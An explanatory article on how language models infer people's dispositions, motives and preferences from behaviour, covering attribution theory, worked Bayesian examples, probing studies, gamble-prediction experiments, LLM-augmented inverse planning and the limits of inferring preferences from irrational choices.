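# How language models infer people's traits, motives and intentions from what they do and say

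## What it takes to infer a disposition from behaviour

Psychologists use the term attribution for inferring the cause of someone's behaviour, such as what the person wants, what kind of person they are or whether they meant any harm. People constantly make such inferences, and so now do large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. A user might paste in an email thread and ask why a colleague is being difficult, or a chatbot might have to work out whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or from someone who intends to poison somebody. Making these inferences well was difficult long before language models existed, and the difficulties appear even in very simple cases.

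Suppose a colleague, Dana, snaps at someone in a meeting. She may be a hostile person, or she may have been sharp because it was the quickest way to stop a bad proposal. She may have slept badly, or the other person may have just talked over her for the third time. All of these explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different expectations. For example, she is more likely to snap at somebody else next week if she is hostile than if she was just tired.

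### Traits, motives, intentions and beliefs

A disposition is a lasting tendency, such as a personality trait or a stable preference. A motive is a person's reason for doing a particular thing, and an intention is what they were trying to bring about by doing it. If Dana snapped in order to stop the proposal, stopping it was her intention. Her motive might have been to save the team's budget, or to protect a rival project of her own. With either motive, she was also acting on the belief that the proposal would pass if nobody objected, and that belief could be false.

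A person can also want something without intending to do it. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, give the example of Brian, who discusses marrying Lisa with his friends and writes about it in his diary, while Lisa still can't tell how serious he is. One useful sign that someone intends something is that they try another way when the first is blocked. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people explain behaviour, repeats an old illustration in which Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. If the chair cuts Dana off and she then emails everyone her objections, the bad-mood theory looks weaker.

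The psychologist Fritz Heider founded attribution theory, the study of how ordinary people explain behaviour, with a 1958 book that made intention central. He divided causes into personal and impersonal. Malle and Ickes (2000) argue that he used "personal causality" to mean intentional action, and that the usual textbook account, which divides causes between the person and the situation, misreads him. Sadness at the thought of a dead brother comes from inside a person, but Heider's scheme counts its cause as impersonal because nobody intends it. He also used "disposition" more broadly than his successors, to include motives and intentions as well as traits.

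The misreading matters because in many experiments people must choose between character and circumstances. Knobe and Malle give the example of a man who runs away because he thinks there is a bear in the room. A bear would be part of the situation, but his belief that there is one is a fact about him, though hardly a trait. Most everyday explanations of deliberate acts are reasons of this sort, and a questionnaire or language model prompt that offers only character and circumstances as options has no category for them.

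The division between person and situation is crude, but it produced one of the best-known findings in psychology. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). When the writer had chosen a side freely, students rated the pro-Castro writer 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer 17.4. Other students were told that an exam question had required the writer to take that side. They still rated the two writers 44.1 and 22.9, a gap of 21 points. Jones and Harris thought a rational reader would see little or no difference.

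Lee Ross, a social psychologist at Stanford, later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. It is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character while giving too little weight to their situation. Finding out whether language models share this habit requires experiments, but we first need some arithmetic to work out whether it is an error at all.

### Bayes' rule for a bad moment in a meeting

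Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For attribution it reads:

P(disposition | act) ∝ P(act | disposition) × P(disposition)

The last term is the prior, how probable the disposition was before anyone saw the act. The term before it is the likelihood, how probable the act would be if the person had that disposition. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, we compute the right-hand side for each candidate explanation and divide each result by the total.

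Suppose Dana snaps in a meeting, and that a hostile person would do so with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.1. An observer who thinks one colleague in ten is hostile gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "hostile" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "not hostile", so the probability that Dana is hostile is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 0.40. A second observer, who has worked in worse offices, thinks three in ten are hostile. The same calculation then gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. The first observer concludes that Dana is probably not hostile and the second that she probably is, even though they watched the same meeting and agree about how hostile and non-hostile people behave.

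Neither observer is likely to notice that the difference lies in their priors. According to APS's *Lee Ross Shares the Evolution of His Signature Work*, Ross came to think the truly fundamental error was the illusion of objectivity, the sense that one sees things as they are. More evidence would help, because the prior matters less as behaviour is repeated. A second, independent outburst raises the two observers' estimates to 0.80 and 0.94. But two outbursts in the same terrible week are not independent, and a person asking a chatbot about a colleague often has only one email to show it.

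The observer also needs a way to estimate the likelihoods. Gerstenberg (2018) notes that inferring mental states from behaviour requires a model of how people choose, and that such models usually assume people pursue their goals efficiently given what they believe. This assumption works well if Dana snaps as a tactic, but badly if she snaps because of insomnia. In that case her snapping serves no goal, and the observer needs some idea of how often tired people snap.

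The situation affects the inference by changing the likelihoods. Say the other person really had interrupted three times, and that this raises the chance of snapping to 0.9 for a hostile person and 0.45 for anyone else. The first observer's probability that the person who snapped is hostile then drops from 0.40 to 0.18. Snapping is weaker evidence of hostility when provoked, but the probability is still above the initial 0.10 because a hostile person is still more likely to snap.

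Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, build their defence of ordinary people on this point. They give situation and disposition a strength each, s and d, and add them to get the log-odds of acting:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

where a is the probability of the act. Their example is a museum with a donation jar, where an average visitor donates half the time when nobody is watching. Seeing someone donate in those conditions should lead an unbiased observer to place them about 0.39 standard deviations above average in generosity. If the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway, the figure rises to 0.75. If a guide has just begged for help to keep the museum open, it falls to 0.08, which is small but more than nothing. The inference vanishes only when practically everyone would give in to the pressure.

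Assigning students a position doesn't guarantee that they will argue for it. Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which fewer than 70% of students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial school policy. A student who loathed Castro might have refused to write a pro-Castro essay, or written something else, so such an essay is some evidence of its author's views even when a teacher assigned it. On their model, readers should ignore an assigned essay almost completely only if compliance exceeds about 98%. They also cite a 1982 study that reversed the task. Readers who were told what the author believed overestimated the influence of outside pressure, which is hard to reconcile with a built-in preference for explaining behaviour by character.

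This is a convincing reply to the claim that any inference from constrained behaviour is a mistake, but a weaker argument that people infer the right amount. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for the priors and the situation strengths, and claim only that the pattern of the results matches. Ross's complaint can also still apply to observers' assumptions, because someone who badly underestimates how many students would obey a teacher can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be unfair to the author. Showing that an observer, human or otherwise, is biased therefore requires knowing what the observer assumed.

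### Getting an attribution out of a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Keeping track of what people want and believe makes it easier to predict what a character in a novel will do, or how a forum will react to a rude post, so this training alone teaches the model a good deal of everyday psychology. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and rewarding the kind of answer its developers want. Before post-training, a model can continue a story about Dana in the voice of an angry colleague or of a personnel handbook. Afterwards it mostly answers in one voice. If the rewards favoured charitable answers, the model will describe Dana more kindly, and readers can't tell from the answer alone whether its estimate of her has changed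 or only its wording.

The obvious way to get an attribution from a model is to describe the meeting and ask for a verdict. The user can ask zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, or with a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Asking takes little effort and works on any model. But the prior and the likelihoods stay hidden, so if two models give different verdicts on Dana, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the prior or the likelihoods.

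Researchers can instead write out Bayes' rule and use the model to fill in the parts. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together from different viewpoints, and the robot has to work out the person's private target. For each candidate target, a language model generates the actions a person with that goal would plausibly take. A second call to the model compares those actions with what the person has actually done, and the resulting score serves as the likelihood. Inverse planning, the wider family of methods that infer goals this way, works best when the acts are choices. Writing out the calculation lets a reader see which number most affected the conclusion and dispute it. However, the numbers still come from the model, and the method can't select an explanation that isn't on the list of candidates.

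Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that some property is present. They fit the weights on texts where they know whether the property is present, then test the probe on new texts.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes for five properties that affect blame, including whether a person acted deliberately, whether they could have foreseen the outcome and whether they had a duty to prevent it. In one of their stories, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings. He doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but his platoon leader does and picks that one. A probe for foreknowledge should give "yes" for the platoon leader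 and "no" for the general. On the controlled stories, Yu and colleagues trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth. Across the whole benchmark, the probes for intention and obligation came close to 90% accuracy in the three larger of their five models, where guessing would give 50%. In most layers of those three models, they also beat a classifier that used only word frequencies.

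A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the output changes. Yu and colleagues checked whether steering towards "intended" raised the blame the model assigned and steering away lowered it. They compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same size and that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Intention and obligation passed this test in all five models at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Controllability, meaning whether the person could have prevented the outcome, shifted judgements only at isolated layers. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot run this kind of test on the leading commercial systems because their activations are not public.

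Examining a model's internal workings can also change what a good test score seems to mean. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. Malle (2003), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, describes it as a framework that links mental states to one another and to behaviour. In the classic test, someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the test-taker must say where the first person will look for it. Language models pass such tests. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced how they do so, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of components in the middle layers tracks whether a representation no longer matches the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story involved an out-of-date photograph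 instead of a mistaken person, and even in tasks without natural language.

So the model seems to handle a false belief much as it handles an old photo. That may be a sound approach, but the test supplies all the information needed to work out the belief, while Dana's colleagues have incomplete information.

### What counts as a right answer

To score a model's attributions, researchers need something to compare them with, which can be the person's own account, other people's judgement, or a verified fact. If a model infers that Dana is hostile, researchers could check this against a questionnaire she fills in, her colleagues' ratings of her, or a count of her outbursts over the following year.

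These three quantities differ in predictable ways. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports two replications of a classic study, with 46 and 817 participants, in which people rated how intentional various behaviours were. The raters agreed well with one another, but those who took the actor's perspective gave higher ratings on average than those who took an observer's. A model that matched the observers' ratings exactly would therefore appear to underrate intentionality when scored against the actors' ratings.

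People's judgements of intention also depend on things other than the person's state of mind. Miller recounts an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents judged that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% judged that he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's indifference is the same in both versions. A model that reproduced both percentages would score perfectly on agreement with people, but the score wouldn't show whether it had understood the chairman.

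How researchers collect the judgements also matters. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts label responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high, and kept only the 7,639 questions on which both gave the same label. This gives the benchmark clear answers but removes the cases on which reasonable people differ, such as Dana's. Even so, the best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the experts' exact label only 58% of the time. Most models matched the labels more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked the people in a story more accurately by blame than by responsibility.

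Self-reports can also be wrong. Dana may sincerely believe she was defending the team, and people explaining their own acts don't usually cite unconscious motives. If colleagues' ratings and self-reports correlated at 0.4 across many such cases, a model that reproduced the colleagues' ratings exactly would also correlate with the self-reports at 0.4. We couldn't tell from that figure whether the model, the colleagues or the people themselves were wrong. A verified fact could settle the matter where one exists. Investigators can sometimes establish that a speaker knew a statement was false, for example, but there is no record of why Dana snapped.

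## Inferring what people want from what they choose

A choice is easier to interpret than an outburst, because an observer can often see what the person turned down. If Dana takes a single black sweet and leaves a bag of four other colours on the table, she probably likes black ones a lot, though she may have just grabbed whatever was nearest. *From Weights to Words* (2026) borrows the term "inversion problem" for the difficulty of separating what a person wanted from the habit, impulse, bias and error that can also affect a choice. The usual solution is to assume that people mostly choose what is best for them, which is reasonable for sweets but less so for gambles, where the assumption is poor.

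### Predicting which gamble people take

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on both kinds of choice. For gambles, they used an existing dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each problem, keeping only the 9,831 problems where the players knew the odds and saw the results. A simple problem of this type offers a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options here have an expected value of $5. When the expected values differ, the textbook rational choice is the option with the higher one.

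People follow that rule loosely. Across the problems, the share of people choosing an option correlated at 0.48 with the choice the rule prescribes. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with what people did. GPT-4-Turbo's correlations were 0.93 and 0.64.

Reasoning improved the predictions. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.48 with people's choices and 0.28 with expected value, and GPT-4-Turbo's answers were best fitted by a mixture in which it sometimes ignored the probabilities. With reasoning, GPT-4o also predicted people's choices better than the expected-value rule does (0.61 against 0.48). So when it departed from the rule, it tended to do so in the same direction as people, but it departed far too rarely. When Liu and colleagues asked about a monkey instead of a person, the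 predictions became less rational and more like real human choices. Their correlation with people's choices was 0.63 for the monkey, and between 0.53 and 0.55 for men and women of various ages.

The 0.94 may overstate how closely GPT-4o's predictions follow expected value. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which strongly encourages calculating expected value. The model also gave the same answer every time it reasoned about a given problem, so its answers couldn't reproduce a 60/40 split in people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, still far above the human figure. An appendix table on the effect of sampling randomness gives 0.54 where the main results have 0.94. Two of the table's entries are identical to those in the table for human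 choices, so the 0.54 may be a copying error.

These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have rerun the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer studies test what models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained to reason, had correlations of 0.86 or more with expected value. The correlations for their conversational counterparts were below 0.5, and no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with those of the human participants. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles worth more than the sure alternative and 3% of those worth less, while the older GPT-4o mini took 83% and 54%.

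In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed expected-value maximisation about as closely when it played the participant (a correlation of 0.93) as when it predicted one (0.94). The two need not match, because a model could maximise expected value itself and still correctly predict that people don't. Whether they still match in current models is an open question.

Models don't always err towards expected value, either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini simulate the lottery choices of real survey respondents, and both were more risk-averse than the respondents. Context can also sway models, as it does people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, and found that the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt framed the purchase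 as a treat or an upgrade instead of a practical necessity. I would therefore read "too rational" as a finding about step-by-step prediction of gambles, well supported by the behaviour of newer reasoning models, and not as a rule for all language models.

### Working backwards from a bag of sweets

The other half of Liu and colleagues' study goes in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It adapts an experiment by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017), in which participants saw 47 choices another person had made between groups of items. The chosen group always contained a target item, X. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. They knew nothing else about the person's tastes, so they had to judge from which items were in each group.

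One prompt in Liu and colleagues' version describes two situations in which someone takes a bag of sweets. In the first, they take a bag holding one black sweet and leave a bag holding a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one. In the second, they have to take the only bag, which holds a yellow, a black, a red and a brown sweet. Which choice is better evidence that the person likes black sweets?

To work this out we need a rule for how people choose. The standard one, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives each bag a total value U and makes better bags more likely without making them certain:

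P(choose bag j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

Suppose that a sweet of any other colour is worth 1 and that a black sweet is worth either 1 (nothing special) or 3 (a favourite), with equal prior probability. The bag of four is then worth 4. Someone with no special liking for black would choose the black sweet over the bag with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁴), about 0.05, and someone who loves black would do so with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁴), about 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the probability that black is a favourite rises from 0.50 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05), or 0.85. The person with only one bag would take it whatever their tastes, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 0.50.

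The same calculation ranks other choices:

| The person takes one black sweet and leaves | Probability if black is nothing special | Probability if black is a favourite | Resulting probability that black is a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| one other sweet | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| two others, in separate bags | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| two others, in the same bag | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| four others, in the same bag | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

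When the items are pleasant, giving up more of them to get one is stronger evidence that the person likes it. Jern and colleagues also used electric shocks. Anybody would rather have one shock than four, so choosing the one is only weak evidence that it is mild. If an ordinary shock is worth −1 and the target shock is worth either −1 or −3, choosing the target over four ordinary shocks raises the probability that it is the milder kind from 0.50 to only 0.57.

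The full models average over all the values the other items might have, whereas I fixed those values here. They then rank the choices either by how much the chooser probably values X or by how likely X is to be the chooser's favourite. For sweets, each ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the one people produced, so people judged these choices almost as an ideal rational observer would.

Language models did well here too. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had every model compare them in pairs (1,081 comparisons) and counted the wins. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlation for sweets dropped to 0.65, and the ranking more closely followed a cruder measure, how surprising the choice was to begin with. For shocks, people's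 rankings differ more from those of the rational models, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to the rational models'.

### Agreeing with observers and misjudging the person

The 0.97 shows that GPT-4o draws the conclusions other observers draw, but not that it is good at working out what people want. Jern and colleagues' participants never learned what the chooser really liked, so they could all have been wrong. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, point out that this is normal, since real-world behavioural data don't include the person's true beliefs and desires.

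The gambles suggest how different observers might make the same mistake. People follow expected value only loosely when they choose for themselves, but they interpret other people's choices as close to rational. Suppose Dana takes a sure $45 over an even chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an observer who expects her to maximise expected value needs a special explanation, such as that she misread the odds or is desperate for cash. A more ordinary explanation is that people often prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a slightly higher expected value. A model that makes the observer's mistake will sound sensible to its user, who would have made it too, and nothing in the conversation will expose it.

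Liu and colleagues suggest that training could produce this pattern, because people who rate a chatbot's answers may reward what they *expect* a person to do, which is more rational than what people actually do. This is plausible but untested. The study also didn't ask anybody to infer preferences from gambles, or to predict other people's gambles, so applying the error from one half of the study to the other requires a small extrapolation. Liu and colleagues do cite a 2006 study in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves.

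Another problem with saying that a model "assumes" people are rational is that it may not have a single assumption. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) describes a character who can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit is in each, and likes or dislikes apples and oranges. The paper then translates every case into a film festival, where one screening is in 5 minutes and another in 90, and action and romance films replace the fruit.

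In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do resembled those of a rational model of human judgement more than those of any simpler alternative. But its inferences about desires in one setting barely predicted its inferences in the other (a correlation of 0.18), while inferences about beliefs carried over much better (0.78). Waiting 85 minutes isn't obviously comparable to walking 50 steps, so some mismatch is reasonable. A mismatch within a single setting is more damaging. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out the desires and beliefs implied by GPT-4o's action predictions, and these didn't match the ones it gave when asked directly. They tested only this model and read its answers from its next-word probabilities, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' zero-shot condition than to their chain-of-thought one. Still, the result means that knowing how a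 model predicts people's actions doesn't tell us how it will infer their desires and beliefs.

### Inverse planning, written out

One response is to have the language model follow a procedure instead of asking it directly for the conclusion. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described one such procedure in a 2009 paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions. An observer can reverse this by asking, for each possible goal, how likely someone with that goal would be to act as this person did. The researchers later applied this approach to a character walking between food trucks, some of them out of sight and possibly absent, and their model's inferences closely matched those of people who watched the same walks.

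These models worked well in small worlds where researchers could list every goal and action by hand. A language model can write the lists instead. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, call their version LAIP. It works like this:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the person wants, 20 of them in the main experiment, and can give each a prior probability.
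2. For each hypothesis separately, it considers the situation as the person sees it and estimates how likely each available action would be.
3. The person acts.
4. The program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. The new probabilities become the priors for the next action, and the procedure returns to step 2.

In their test, a man at a food court can at first see only that the Chinese restaurant is open. He walks on until he sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to eat Chinese food. Walking on suggests that Chinese food isn't his favorite, even though he ate it, because someone who liked it best would probably have stopped there at the start. Turning back isn't evidence that he dislikes Japanese food, because by then he knew he couldn't have any.

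With 20 equally likely hypotheses, "Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican" starts at 5%. After the man moved, LAIP with GPT-4o raised its probability to 48.4%. A single chain-of-thought call raised it to 11.9%, while asking directly for the probabilities gave 1.2%, below the initial 5%. When the man turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP lowered the probability to 0.3% and shifted much of it to explanations such as choosing at random or for convenience.

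Gelpí and colleagues then compared several versions with an optimal observer, a program that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed model of the diner without using a language model. All versions received the same hypotheses and were tested on ten different walks. The table gives correlations between each version's probabilities and the optimal observer's.

| Language model | LAIP, Bayes' rule in code | LAIP, model applies Bayes' rule | All LAIP steps in one call | Ordinary chain of thought | Zero-shot |
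|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o improved most from being told which steps to take, and somewhat more from being asked about each hypothesis in a separate call. Doing the arithmetic in code made no real difference for GPT-4o, but it raised GPT-3.5's correlation from about zero to 0.62. Even the smallest model apparently had some idea of what a lover of Japanese food would do next, but couldn't combine such judgments by itself. I expect current reasoning models to need much less of this help, although these results can't confirm that.

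LAIP also did well on a public benchmark about people looking for things in a flat. On questions about the person's goal, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The gain varied widely by question type. LAIP scored 80.4% on questions where the person had just updated a belief, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4 alone, but only 46.6% on questions where the person's belief was false.

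An artificial diner has whatever preferences the experimenters gave it, so a better test is a real person whose goal is known to the researchers but not to the machine. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* paired a building robot with five such people, all graduate students. The robot initially gave each of four possible goals a probability of 0.25, and its average probability for the right one rose after both of the updates it had time to make. Pairs finished in 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the same robot worked without inferring the goal. These results are encouraging, but the study was a pilot, and the researchers supplied the four candidate goals.

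### What the procedure still takes from the model

When the list of possible explanations is open, the language model has to generate the right one before the calculation can evaluate it. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may also generate stereotyped explanations, which the calculation then makes look like rational conclusions.

In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model also decides which mental states to consider. It starts with a few variables, such as a goal and a belief, and adds others or looks further back in time if the answer remains uncertain. The system scores each candidate set of variables by how confident the resulting answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. This is a sensible way to save computation, but the score doesn't penalize confident wrong answers.

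Another common mistake is to use evidence that the person never had. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did or heard. In a test where somebody moves an object out of a character's sight, adding these records raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%. The system correctly identified the object's real location in every case, with or without the records. With GPT-4o, the complete system scored 95% on the benchmark about searching a flat, although this isn't directly comparable with LAIP's score on the goal questions.

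I think the likelihoods are the weakest point. Another example from Gelpí and colleagues shows both how they help and how they can fail. A simulated office worker, Alice, eats lunch four times, and a colleague has to guess her favourite food. She picks Thai once. The other times, circumstances keep her from eating what she would like. For instance, one day she is in a tiny town with only fast food, and another day she is ill and needs something plain. When asked directly, GPT-4o put a 62% probability on her liking comfort food, cheap meals or simple home cooking. LAIP discounted the forced choices and put a combined 37% on Thai and Indian food, both of which were true favourites. But it split that figure almost equally between the two, although Alice had never been seen eating Indian food, so the likelihoods apparently did little to distinguish them.

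To produce a likelihood, the language model has to predict what a person with a given goal would do. In Liu and colleagues' gambles, predictions of this kind had people choosing more rationally than they really do. Comparing the model with the optimal observer can't reveal such an error, because that observer assumes that diners head efficiently for their favourite restaurant and move at random only 1% of the time. Under that assumption, one wrong turn is evidence of about 99 to 1 against the preference it contradicts, but if people stray from their plans 20% of the time, it is only 4 to 1. Bayes' rule works with either percentage, but someone who regularly acts against their own preferences would need a different model of choice.

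## Inferring what people want when their choices conflict

Some people smoke every day but wish to quit. A method that treats a smoker's choices as roughly the best ones for her will correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow, but it will wrongly infer that smoking is what she values. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to avoid this mistake by building some common human failings into the model of choice.

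### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Their main example is a walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This route is odd whatever she likes best, because she should have kept walking if she wanted the café, and the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

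The basic choice rule resembles the one for bags of sweets:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility)

Expected utility is how well the person expects things to turn out, immediately and later, if she takes the action. When α is 0, she acts at random, and as α grows, she picks the best action more reliably. On its own, the rule can explain Alice's detour only as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues therefore added hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience. It divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. But when the 30th day comes, she takes the $100. A k of 1 is unrealistically steep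 for money, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal. Discounting by a fixed percentage per day never produces it, because the extra 30 days shrink the value of both sums by the same factor.

The doughnut works in the same way. Each restaurant in the model has an immediate utility and another that arrives one step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 when eaten and −4 a step later, while lunch at the café is worth nothing at first and 10 a step later. With k = 1, Alice's valuations change as she walks:

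| Alice's position | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Start (doughnut 3 steps away, café 5) | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| One step from the doughnut shop | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 4.00 | 2.50 |

Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive agent. She assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, so she doesn't expect to give in to the doughnut. Beth, a sophisticated agent, has the same tastes and impatience but predicts that she would give in. If a detour to the café takes 7 steps, lunch there is worth 1.11 to her at the start. A doughnut from the nearer branch, two steps away, is worth 1.00, so she takes the detour.

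### Inferring the failing along with the preference

To interpret a walk, the program models many possible agents. Each has a set of tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, a discount rate k, a noise level α, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed steps, then uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these properties together.

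If Alice knows which shops are open, the program concludes from her walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth might not know that, another possible explanation for her detour is that she was on her way to get noodles.

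In another test, the program was given three walks by one agent, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The 0.59 rises if the program assigns a lower prior probability to erratic behaviour.

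Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the walks. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two episodes suggesting that the agent liked the café best, then rated four explanations of a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding it highest for Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing such episodes. Their three leading explanations for each walk matched the program's, but false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

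The experiment matching the three-walk test is less convincing than it looks. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The paper reports a margin of 7 points, but if each person answered once, that is only one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about 14 points either way. Participants were therefore split roughly evenly. They clearly weren't just counting visits, but random guessing would also have produced a roughly even split.

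### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Evans and colleagues chose which failings to include. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it doesn't work to instead let the program consider every possible failing and favour the simplest explanation that fits.

One approach splits a person into a reward function R, which gives how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair of p and R fits if p(R) equals her observed behaviour. Any reward function fits when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless.

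Suppose Dana throws out her biscuits every Sunday and buys more every Monday. Here are five explanations:

| What Dana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Fewer biscuits | Plans sensibly, but gives in when biscuits are within reach |
| To throw biscuits out on Sundays and buy them on Mondays | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| To keep biscuits on Sundays and not buy them on Mondays | Always does what she wants least |
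| More biscuits | Plans against her own wishes, but fulfils them when biscuits are within reach |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but anybody trying to help Dana needs to know which is right. A helpful assistant would leave biscuits off the shopping list if the first were true, and order extra if the last were. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation. Real observers know much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in new settings, even when a model of the world guides its behaviour.

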